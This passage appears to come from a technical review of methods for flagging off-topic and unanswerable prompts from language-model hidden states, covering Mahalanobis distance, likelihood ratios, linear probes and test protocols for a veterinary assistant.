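Newer models can be much less isotropic than LLaMA-7B appeared to be. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random hidden states in Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and OPT-6.7B. These hidden states came from individual tokens, mostly in middle layers, whereas Liu and colleagues used whole sentences and the last layer, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But anyone using vectors from a middle layer can't assume that they are spread out.

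Average cosine also doesn't show how evenly the variance is spread across directions. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both have an average cosine of 0.99, but at the layer that Holmström and colleagues examined, two directions hold 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while the same share takes 3,477 directions in OPT-6.7B. OPT's high value therefore comes mainly from a shared offset, which subtracting the mean removes. Qwen3's vectors would still vary mostly in two directions after that subtraction. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) measures this spread separately with IsoScore, which is 1 when the variance is the same in every direction.

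A larger problem for the explanation is that cosine distance can work well on crowded vectors. In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, frozen RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.998 with cosine distance when newsgroup posts were the reference set. On the sentiment data, frozen OPT-6.7B reached 0.983 with cosine distance and 0.982 with Mahalanobis distance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if familiar prompts have a similarity of 0.9995 to their closest reference vector and unfamiliar ones 0.9985, the AUROC is the same as it would be with 0.9 and 0.3.

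Crowding makes cosine distance less effective when the shared directions hide the relevant differences. RoBERTa's results on the sentiment data are consistent with this, since cosine distance scored 0.919 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.971.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested when this happens by comparing 19 measures on 19 models, using sentence similarity instead of unfamiliar prompts. In nine models, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative measure beat cosine similarity by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with the correct answers. In the other ten, the gain was 0.001. Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine similarity's performance. The share of variance in the largest coordinate is therefore a more useful check than the average cosine, and dividing each coordinate by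 its standard deviation is a simple correction to try.

### Newer frozen models

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, repeated the frozen test on Qwen3 models without category labels. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens and fitted one mean and one covariance matrix with a ridge. They compared this Mahalanobis distance with their own method, ReSCOPED, which trains a network of about eight million parameters to remove random noise from familiar hidden states. From this network they obtain s(z), an estimate of the direction in which the density of familiar vectors rises fastest, and compute

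T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where κ(z) measures how sharply the logarithm of the density curves downward around z. If the vectors followed a standard normal distribution, s(z) would be −z and κ(z) would be D, so T would be the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by D. For other distributions, T can reflect local structure that a single covariance matrix misses. ReSCOPED flags a prompt if its T is rare among familiar prompts, whether it is high or low. In principle it could therefore also catch tight groups of unfamiliar prompts whose distances are too small.

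The AUROCs below are for requests outside CLINC150's categories and for texts from other sources than the sentiment dataset SST:

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

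On CLINC150, larger models did better, and even the smallest Qwen3 model beat the best fine-tuned BERT (0.821). On SST, however, frozen BERT with Mahalanobis distance beat all three Qwen3 models, and fine-tuned BERT reached 0.981. Size therefore seems to help more with near-OOD requests than with text from other sources, as it did in LLaMA. The gap between the two methods nearly vanished for the 4B model, so there is little reason to train the extra network. ReSCOPED is fast enough for live use, though, adding 5.4 milliseconds per prompt before the model starts its reply.

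*Trust The Typical* runs each prompt through three embedding models trained to place similar texts close together, rather than using the chat model's hidden states. Its reference set held about 40,000 safe prompts. For each model, it computes four statistics about neighbors, such as whether the prompt falls inside the neighborhood of any reference prompt, and fits a density model or a boundary to the resulting twelve numbers. The version with a boundary reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 on six collections of toxic or hateful text. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive texts in one collection, it flagged 2% of safe prompts.

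The method did much worse on harmful requests that read like ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.58 on XSTest. Many of the toxic texts are online comments and posts, while the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, so the difference in format may account for some of the high scores. Two of the four statistics also depend on a prompt's neighbors among the other test prompts, so a toxic post can get different values in a batch of similar posts than on its own. A builder should therefore test the method on the mix of prompts that the live system receives.

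The paper also reports poor results for older detectors, including AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65 for relative Mahalanobis distance on the toxic texts. But in a separate comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944. The poor results therefore don't show that distances in general fail at this task.

A broader benchmark gives a less favorable picture of off-topic detection. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, built test sets from eight text datasets and combined many embeddings with ten detectors. The language models weren't quite frozen, since the versions tested had extra training for producing embeddings. Averaged over the detectors, the results depended strongly on what made a text unfamiliar:

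- With one class of Wikipedia topics as the reference set and four others as unfamiliar, the best embedding reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the class.
- With positive movie reviews as the reference set and negative ones as unfamiliar, results ranged from 0.44 to 0.56, which is close to guessing.
- With abstracts from psychology as the reference set and those from other sciences as unfamiliar, results ranged from 0.40 to 0.67.

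The weak result for movie reviews is understandable, because positive and negative reviews share a subject and most of their vocabulary. The result for abstracts is more worrying for anyone building a detector, because the abstracts differ in subject. But they are all academic prose, and variation among psychology papers may outweigh the difference between fields. Neural networks trained for anomaly detection did no better than simple methods such as nearest neighbors.

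### Likelihood ratios

A builder who has a fine-tuned model and its original version can compare the probabilities that they give to a prompt instead of measuring a distance. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tune a model on familiar text and compute

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of familiar text, so a high ratio of the base model's probability to the chat model's suggests that a prompt is unfamiliar. This is the same idea as the relative Mahalanobis distance, with the base model as the background. The ratio requires no category labels, but both models have to process every prompt, while a distance score uses hidden states that the chat model computes anyway.

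The ratio from Llama 2 7B reached an AUROC of 1.000 on each of three far-OOD datasets, with newsgroup posts as the reference set. The table compares its near-OOD results with those of Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance, which uses a fine-tuned encoder and category labels.

| Dataset | Likelihood ratio, no labels | Mahalanobis, with labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.993 | 0.978 |
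| CLINC150 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gap on CLINC150 to its 150 familiar categories, which give a method that uses labels much more to learn from. Frozen Qwen3-4B reached 0.903 on CLINC150 without labels. The ratio doesn't appear to offer much more than a plain distance on this dataset, though the two studies may have split the data differently.

The ratio can fail on short questions. The researchers tested MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on math problems, using math questions as the familiar prompts. For general questions from two reading-comprehension datasets, the ratio's AUROCs were 0.21 and 0.13, so it usually ranked them as more familiar than math. The AUROCs rose to 0.64 and 0.61 when the researchers had the model write an answer first and computed the ratio on that answer alone. With this method, the model can't decline a question before generating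 anything.

Taking the ratio can also cancel part of the signal when text is improbable under both models. This may happen with spam text messages because they often contain deliberate misspellings. On a set of such messages, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.96 for the plain probability.

### Would counting words work as well?

The nearly perfect far-OOD results don't show that the task requires a language model. When Zhang and colleagues used plain probability to separate newsgroup posts from the sentiment sentences, the AUROC was 0.008, because nearly every unfamiliar sentence received a higher probability than the posts. They attribute this to length, since the posts are much longer and each additional token lowers the probability of the whole text. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.992, about the same as LLaMA's hidden states reached with this reference set,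 so a rule that flags short texts might do nearly as well on this pair of datasets.

Length can't explain every result. For movie reviews, plain probability had an AUROC of 0.76, so reversing it would give only 0.24, but the likelihood ratio still separated the reviews perfectly from the posts. Vocabulary might explain the results, however. A bag-of-words detector represents a text by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. Liu and colleagues didn't include one, but Xiao and Fan tested a similar method that averages the GloVe vectors of the words in each text. GloVe gives each word the same vector in every context, and averaging discards word order.

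On the five sets of Wikipedia topics, GloVe reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88. It beat LLaMA-2 on all five when LLaMA-2 had been further trained only to predict hidden words. The language models overtook GloVe after training on text similarity. Word content alone therefore detects a change of topic fairly well. Liu and colleagues' far-OOD texts often also differ from the reference set in format and length, so a bag-of-words detector would probably do well on most of them.

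Distance scores should have more trouble with near-OOD prompts, which share their main words with familiar ones. Liu and colleagues describe a test in which questions about account balances were familiar and questions about bills were not. Fine-tuned RoBERTa accepted most of the bill questions as familiar, including "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually classified them correctly but still accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

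A builder can find out whether hidden states are worth using with a short comparison:

1. Count the words in each prompt, giving rare words more weight, and compute the cosine distance to the closest reference prompt.
2. Compute a second simple score from length alone, such as how far a prompt's token count lies from the reference average.
3. Compare the AUROC and FAR@95 of both with those of the hidden-state distance on the same off-topic prompts.
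4. Repeat the comparison on familiar and off-topic prompts of similar length.

If counting words does equally well, either the system doesn't need hidden states for this job or the test prompts are too easy. For the veterinary practice, questions about rabbits or an owner's own prednisone would make a better test than questions about the capital of Australia, which would be too easy to flag.

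## Testing on unanswerable questions

An unanswerable prompt can look almost exactly like an answerable one, and two such prompts form a minimal pair. For example, the problem "A dog weighs 12 kg and needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How many milligrams is that?" has the answer 60. Changing "weighs 12 kg" to "is 12 months old" makes the problem unanswerable, because a dog's age doesn't determine its weight.

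The two prompts share most of their words and call for the same kind of reply, so their hidden states probably lie close together, near the many dosing questions in the veterinary practice's reference set. Leaving out the animal's weight may well shift the hidden state, but dosing questions also differ in drug, species, phrasing and length, and a Mahalanobis distance adds up all of these differences.

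### A shift along one direction

A short calculation shows how much the other differences can hide. It assumes that familiar vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance matrix, and that unanswerable prompts have the same covariance matrix but a different mean. After whitening, the steps for 4,096 dimensions are as follows:

1. Each coordinate of a familiar prompt has mean 0 and variance 1. Its square averages 1 and has a variance of 2.
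2. The squared distance is the sum of 4,096 such squares. It averages 4,096, with a variance of 8,192 and a standard deviation of about 90.5.
3. Suppose unanswerable prompts are shifted by three standard deviations along one direction. The square of that coordinate then averages 1 + 3² = 10, so the squared distance averages 4,105, with a standard deviation of about 90.7.
4. The difference between a random unanswerable prompt and a random familiar one averages 9 and has a standard deviation of about 128. It is positive with a probability of Φ(9/128), or about 0.53, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability is the AUROC.

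Using only the shifted coordinate gives an AUROC of Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98. With each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar prompts, the distance score accepts 94% of the unanswerable ones and the single coordinate accepts 9%.

A shift of three standard deviations is realistic. Kamiński and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98 for linear classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of unanswerable question, which would correspond to shifts of about 2.2 to 2.9 standard deviations. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) scores a prompt by its component along a single direction, as in the calculation. Finding that direction requires labelled examples, which a distance score doesn't use.

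A distance score flags unanswerable prompts better when they differ from familiar ones in other ways. The table gives results from the same approximation for several cases. Its last column gives the AUROC of the best single direction.

| How unanswerable prompts differ | Squared distance | Best single direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 3 standard deviations along one direction | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Shift of 0.2 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 coordinates | 0.90 | 1.00 |
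| Shift of 13 standard deviations, in a different random direction for each prompt | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Same mean, 5% more variance in every direction | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Same mean, 5% less variance in every direction | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the second row, a single coordinate would give an AUROC of only 0.56, but the small shifts together add 164 to the squared distance. In the third and fourth rows, a distance beats any linear classifier because there is no common direction. The last row is the problem Saghir described for tight groups, where the score ranks most unanswerable prompts as more familiar than the answerable ones. A builder has to test which row applies to a given kind of unanswerable question.

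Comparing only the two members of each minimal pair can overstate how well a distance works. If the members differ only by the shift of three standard deviations, all other coordinates cancel, and the unanswerable member has the larger distance in about 93% of pairs. But a live system receives one prompt at a time and has to compare its distance with a fixed threshold, so the relevant figure is the AUROC of 0.53 over all prompts.

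### When word counts give the answer away

A high AUROC can also come from the way a dataset was put together. Kamiński and colleagues checked for this with a TF-IDF classifier, a bag-of-words method that gives rare words more weight. They trained and tested it on the same datasets as their hidden-state classifiers:

| Dataset | Why questions are unanswerable | How the classes differ | AUROC from word counts |
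|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | No one knows the answer | Different sources | 0.94 |
| KUQ | No one knows the answer | Different sources | 0.94 |
| SUM | The math problem lacks information | Small edits to the same problem | 0.24 |
| MuSiQue | The supplied text lacks information | Same question, one paragraph replaced | 0.48 |

A distance score could do well on SelfAware and KUQ by detecting differences in style, because each dataset takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. A word-count classifier trained on either dataset reached 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so the two share this flaw and neither can serve as a check on the other.

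The 0.24 on SUM probably comes from the split into training and test parts, and doesn't mean that word counts work in reverse. If a pair is divided between the two parts, the classifier learns the label of one member and gives it to the near-copy in the test part, whose correct label is the opposite. Keeping both members in the same part should bring the result closer to 0.5.

If a dataset has this flaw, a builder can still reduce its influence. Kamiński and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the prompt's word frequencies, subtracted the prediction and trained their classifiers on what remained. On SelfAware the AUROC dropped from about 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92, so the hidden states contained some information beyond word frequencies. The same subtraction would work before fitting a distance score. It leaves some differences between the sources, such as word order, so well-matched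 questions are still preferable.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe a way to build hard unanswerable cases for questions about a supplied text. They took real Google searches, each with a Wikipedia article and a marked paragraph that contains the answer. To make a question unanswerable, they supplied the unmarked paragraph whose embedding was most similar to the question's. This keeps the subject nearly the same, but a person should check that the new paragraph lacks the answer.

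### Prompt distances on matched questions

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, tested distance scores directly on matched prompts and got partly favorable results. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Du averaged each prompt's last-layer hidden states over its tokens, subtracted the mean of all prompts in the run, and computed the cosine distance to the mean of the answerable prompts of the same type. There were three types:

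- In the math pairs, an undefined quantity replaces a defined one. "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" becomes "What is the last Fibonacci number?"
- The code pairs ask what a Python expression returns. One asks for the maximum of a list of numbers and then for the maximum of an empty list, which causes an error.
- The factual pairs ask about the future or about things that don't exist, such as the currency of Atlantis instead of Japan.

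The table shows the range across the three models. The p-value is the share of random label shuffles that produced a difference in average distance at least as large as the observed one.

| Type | Pairs | AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | Below 0.0001 |
| Code | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.008–0.155 |
| Factual | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.36–0.57 |

The p-values are more informative than the AUROCs because Du computed the reference mean from the same answerable prompts that the test then scored, which makes those prompts look more familiar than new ones would. For example, ten equally long vectors at right angles to each other each have a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their mean, while a new vector at right angles to all ten has a cosine of 0. Du's random reassignments of the labels include this effect because they recompute the mean each time. For the factual questions,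 about a third to a half of the reassignments produced at least as large a difference as the real labels, so an AUROC of 0.7 is probably close to what chance gives in that test. The code results are also inconclusive for Llama and Mistral.

The math result is too strong to be chance. It would also be useful in practice, because the distance is available before the model replies and outperformed searching the finished reply for refusal phrases, which scored 0.63 to 0.73. When Du checked 20 of the unanswerable math prompts, both Llama and Qwen had made up answers to ten of them.

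But the distance may reflect differences in wording. Du prints six of the math pairs as examples. On these six, treating longer questions as unanswerable gives an AUROC of 0.72, and treating questions with fewer numbers as unanswerable gives 0.83, about as good as the hidden states did on all 50 pairs. The sample is small, but it shows that the pairs are not matched closely enough to rule out such cues. In one pair, "What is 17 multiplied by 19?" becomes "What is 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter?" Anyone can answer the second question by looking up the number of known moons.

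Two further results are consistent with wording affecting the distances. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable math prompts lay closer to the mean of the factual questions than to the mean of the math questions. In a test on 20 pairs, the difference in distance was largest in layers 2 to 5, which are still close to the input words, and mostly shrank toward the output. Du acknowledges that unusual wording could explain the separation.

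Even if the effect is real, it may not extend to the prednisone question. Asking for the last Fibonacci number introduces a contradiction, while the prednisone question contains nothing odd and only omits the patient's weight.

### Questions about invented names

Distance scores should work well on invented names, because a name no one has used before is both unfamiliar and impossible to answer questions about. Questions about such names rest on a false premise, which the three grounds of Kamiński and colleagues don't cover, so results on these questions belong in a separate group. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucinations, includes prompts about made-up animals, plants and medicines, such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." It also uses language models to invent businesses, events and products. *PhantomBench* (2026) combines words or word fragments from real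 names and terms, then discards any result that appears in a very large collection of web text.

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks: the HalluLens questions, short factual answers, long factual answers, and replies based on supplied text. They used three models, which made 12 combinations of task and model. Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12. A robust density score, which applies kernel PCA and then a robust covariance estimate, was among the five worst in 7.

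For the invented names, a positive case is a reply that accepts the name as real, and a negative case is one that declines to describe it. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Robust density score | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Number of tokens in the reply | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
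| *Share of replies that accept the name* | *94%* | *96%* | *83%* |

All three distance-based scores did worse than reply length with every model. With the two smaller models, they usually gave refusals higher distances than made-up descriptions. The reference set is a likely reason. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the scores to 1,000 examples from the same task and averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each reply. If the models accepted invented names as often in those examples as in the test, the reference set consisted mostly of made-up descriptions, and refusals were the unusual replies. This would also explain why the AUROCs were higher for Llama 2 13B, which refused more often.

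A second problem is the small number of examples. The hidden states of these models have 4,096 or 5,120 entries, so with only 1,000 examples, new replies can lie much farther out than the ones used for fitting. Results from another score suggest that they did. That score averages a reply's percentile ranks among the fitting examples for Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own words are under its predictions. In all 12 combinations, its AUROC was within 0.01 of that of perplexity alone. This would happen if nearly every new reply lay beyond all the fitting replies, because its distance would then always rank at or near 100%. The robust density score reduces the number of dimensions first, which should avoid this problem, but it did no better on invented names with Llama 2 13B.

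Agnimo and colleagues offer a more general reason for the poor results across tasks. The same model produces both correct and hallucinated replies, so the hidden states behind a hallucinated reply need not be unusual. They advise against using these scores without first testing them on the data in question.

That advice is sound for scores on replies, but the experiment doesn't show how well a distance score on the prompt would work. Every question in the task contained an invented name, so there were no questions about real names to compare with. Du's factual pairs allow that comparison, but there are only ten, and they also include questions about the future.

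A better test would start from real questions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a factual question and replaces its main name with a fictional one of the same type, such as a person or a building, leaving every other word unchanged. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studies a family of Polish language models. For athletes, cities, writers and musicians, it uses 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. If a score gives the obscure and invented names equally high distances, it is detecting rare names and can't tell which of them are invented.

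The difference matters to the veterinary practice. The assistant may have no information about an obscure drug or an invented one, so it should not answer about either from memory. But someone could look up the obscure drug in a reference book, while an owner who asks about a nonexistent drug should check the name on the package.

Name length needs checking too, since invented names are not in the model's vocabulary and so tend to split into more tokens. Despite an attempt to match name lengths in the study of Polish models, token count alone still distinguished famous athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 or 0.61 depending on the tokenizer.

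### A test protocol

A builder can write minimal pairs for each reason that a question might be unanswerable. These examples would suit the veterinary assistant:

| Reason | Answerable prompt | Unanswerable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question lacks information | My 12 kg dog needs 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much is that? | My 12-month-old dog needs 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much is that? |
| The supplied text lacks information | How long does this drug act? (The leaflet gives the duration.) | How long does this drug act? (The leaflet gives the storage time instead.) |
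| No one knows | Which flea treatment sold best in 2015? | Which flea treatment will sell best in 2055? |
| The name is invented | Can I give my dog prednisone with food? | Can I give my dog prednavole with food? |

The first pair keeps a number in both prompts, so counting numbers can't separate them. The third still differs in tense, which is hard to avoid in questions about the future. The test then takes six steps:

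1. Write enough pairs. With n pairs and an AUROC near 0.5, the standard error is about √(1/(6n)), or 0.13 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 50. Distinguishing 0.53 from 0.50 takes roughly 750 pairs.
2. Have a second person try to answer every prompt, including the ones meant to be unanswerable. This catches mistakes such as the question about Jupiter's moons.
3. Leave all test pairs out of the fit. If any step requires training on pairs, keep both members of each pair in the same part of the data.
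4. Run the same word-count and length baselines as for off-topic prompts, and add the count of numbers. For invented names, add the number of tokens in the name and a group of obscure real names.
5. Report the AUROC and FAR@95 over all prompts, with answerable prompts as the familiar ones and unanswerable prompts as the unfamiliar ones. The share of pairs in which the unanswerable member scores higher is useful only for diagnosis.
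6. Report the results for each reason separately. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on invented names and 0.5 on missing quantities averages 0.7, but it would be no help with the prednisone question.

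## Training a probe instead

A linear probe uses labelled examples to find the direction in which unanswerable prompts differ from answerable ones. In the earlier calculation with a shift of three standard deviations, that direction gave an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.53 for a distance score. However, someone has to collect and label unanswerable prompts to train the probe.

Much of the later work follows a 2023 experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues, who gave three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters questions about a supplied passage, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each dataset. They trained a linear classifier on the final-layer hidden state of the first token in each reply to predict whether the passage answered the question. The classifier separated the two groups well, even when the model went on to make up an answer. A classifier trained on one dataset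 also worked on the others.

### How to train one

Kamiński and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so their probe gives a result before the model replies. Their procedure is a good template:

1. Collect labelled prompts, half of them answerable. They used about 600 from each dataset.
2. Run the model once on each prompt in its chat template and save the last token's hidden state at every layer.
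3. Standardize each coordinate, using means and standard deviations from the training prompts alone.
4. Fit a logistic regression at each layer. It gives a prompt with hidden state h the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · h + b))) of being unanswerable. The fit chooses w and b to minimize −Σ_i log p_i + (λ/2)‖w‖², where p_i is the probability of the correct label for prompt i.
5. Choose λ by cross-validation within the training prompts. They tried regularization strengths from 10⁻⁴ to 10².
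6. Choose the layer by cross-validation too, then test on prompts that played no part in any of these steps.

The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is essential because, with 800 distinct prompts and 4,096 entries per vector, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training prompts is therefore not evidence that the probe works. To check for leaks between training and test data, Kamiński and colleagues also trained probes on shuffled labels and got test AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected if there is no leak.

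The way a probe's weights are limited during fitting matters even more when the test data differ from the training data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, rather than whether the question is answerable. They report the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much answer quality improves as a system rejects the answers with the worst scores. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows results averaged over Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with 1,800 training examples per probe.

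| Probe on middle-layer hidden states | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on a mix without the test dataset | Trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, exact least-squares fit | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact fit with a ridge penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact fit on principal components | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Small neural network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

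The exact fit probably did badly because 1,800 examples can't determine about 4,000 weights. Gradient descent starts from small weights and stops before it reaches the exact solution, so it acts like a penalty on large weights. On other tasks, the linear probe trained with gradient descent did as well as the neural network.

Layer choice also matters more when the probe is trained on other tasks. With training data from the same dataset as the test data, the neural network scored 0.58 on middle-layer states and 0.52 on final-layer states. Trained on other tasks, it scored 0.25 and −0.05, respectively. Little of this difference shows up in cross-validation on familiar data, so if two layers are nearly tied, the one closer to the middle is the safer choice.

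Wrong labels are another source of error. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* includes a manual review of 100 misclassified questions about supplied passages, which found that 26 of the questions were mislabeled. Many of these were marked unanswerable because an annotator had selected a different paragraph as the answer, although the supplied one might also contain it. Reading a probe's most confident errors is therefore an easy way to find and correct wrong labels.

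### A probe as a difference between two distances

Labelled examples can also turn a distance score into a probe. Suppose answerable prompts have mean μ_a, unanswerable prompts have mean μ_u, and both have the covariance matrix Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distances to the two means are

d_a²(h) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_aᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_aᵀΣ⁻¹μ_a

d_u²(h) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h − 2μ_uᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_uᵀΣ⁻¹μ_u

Both contain the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, the only one that is quadratic in h. Subtraction removes it:

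d_a²(h) − d_u²(h) = 2(μ_u − μ_a)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_aᵀΣ⁻¹μ_a − μ_uᵀΣ⁻¹μ_u

The difference has the form w · h + b, with w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ_u − μ_a). It is positive when the prompt lies closer to the unanswerable mean, and classifying prompts by its sign is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, half the difference is the log odds that the prompt is unanswerable. Logistic regression uses the same linear form for the log odds but fits w and b directly, without estimating Σ.

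The earlier two-dimensional example shows what the second mean adds. Let (3, 1) now be the answerable mean and (5, 2) the unanswerable mean, with variances of 4 and 0.25 as before. The Mahalanobis difference is then h₁ + 8h₂ − 16. The last column uses Euclidean distances to the same two means.

| Query | d_a² | d_a² − d_u² | Same difference, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 2.25 | −2 | 7 |
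| (3, 2.5) | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| (3, −0.5) | 9 | −17 | −8 |
| (6, 2) | 6.25 | 6 | 9 |

The queries (3, 2.5) and (3, −0.5) lie 1.5 units from the answerable mean in opposite directions, so a one-class distance gives them the same score for any choice of Σ. The first lies toward the unanswerable mean and the second away from it, so the difference between the distances to the two means classifies only the first as unanswerable. Labels for both classes therefore matter more than the formula. The formula still has some effect, since the Euclidean difference reverses the classification of the first two queries.

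Stronger regularization moves both LDA and logistic regression toward difference-in-means. As shrinkage pulls Σ toward a multiple of the identity matrix, the LDA direction w turns toward μ_u − μ_a, the difference between the means. As λ grows, logistic regression on balanced classes also approaches the difference between the means, in its standardized coordinates. The three methods therefore differ mostly in how much they use the data's covariance.

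The calculation with a shift of three standard deviations also gives a rough idea of how many labels a probe needs. Suppose the builder knows Σ from plenty of unlabelled prompts, whitens the vectors and estimates each mean from n labelled prompts. Sampling error then adds a random component of squared length 2D/n to the estimated direction. With a true shift of δ, the AUROC is about Φ(δ²/√(2(δ² + 2D/n))). For δ = 3 and D = 4,096:

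| Labelled prompts per class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |
| Both means known exactly | 0.98 |

A probe trained on ten examples per class already beats the distance score's 0.53. Real hidden states seem to be easier to classify than those in this model. The probes of Kamiński and colleagues, trained on only about 240 prompts per class, did better than the predictions in the table, probably because the relevant differences are larger than in the model or the noise occupies fewer directions.

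### Methods in between

Several published detectors lie between a one-class distance and a logistic probe. The simplest uses the direction from *Detecting (Un)answerability*, which is the mean hidden state of unanswerable questions minus that of answerable ones. Ranking prompts by their component along this direction gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between their squared Euclidean distances to the two means.

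The method computes one candidate direction for each layer and for each template token after the user's text. To choose among them, the researchers add each candidate to the model's hidden state and measure how much this raises the model's chance of starting its reply with the first token of "unanswerable". At the highest strength they tried, adding the chosen direction made the models abstain on about 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones.

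One study compared the direction with a logistic probe in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using four datasets of questions about supplied passages. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the direction caught 84% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 82% in Gemma, while the probe caught 87% and 86%. On datasets absent from training, the share caught fell by an average of 7 percentage points for the direction and 30 for the probe.

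That comparison makes the direction look better than it is, because a detector can catch more unanswerable questions by flagging nearly everything. With Llama, the direction from SQuAD 2.0 caught 98% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, but its F1 score was only 49%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, averaged here over the answerable and unanswerable classes. A new threshold, chosen on labelled MuSiQue questions, raised the score to 77%, so the direction had ranked the questions fairly well but the old threshold didn't fit the new dataset. The researchers recalibrated only the direction, so the logistic probe might have improved with a new threshold too. They didn't test a distance to answerable prompts alone.

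*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation filter based on Mahalanobis distances to two means, one for safe prompts and one for harmful prompts. Both classes share a covariance matrix, so each layer's boundary is an LDA boundary. The filter weights the results from all layers and drops the least useful ones. On eight collections of harmful and safe prompts, the version for OLMo 2 7B averaged an F1 of 90.2%, compared with 88.9% for the best separate moderation model. About 1,000 training prompts were enough for competitive performance.

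To test the formula, they compared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances to the same two means. At the last layer, Mahalanobis distance raised F1 by 6 to 10 points in four models, such as from 77.2% to 86.3% with Llama. A good covariance matrix therefore helps when labels for both classes are available. They did not test distance to safe prompts alone. The printed probability formula needs checking before reuse, because it raises e to the unsquared distance without a minus sign, while the Gaussian formula requires an exponent of −½d².

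Labels can come from a language model instead of people. In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues prompted a language model to write true and false answers to the same questions. They fitted one Gaussian to each group's hidden states and scored a new answer by the difference between its two Mahalanobis distances. Each Gaussian has its own covariance matrix, so the quadratic terms don't cancel and the boundary is curved. It can separate groups that differ in spread, but it needs two covariance estimates, and they keep only the five largest components of each.

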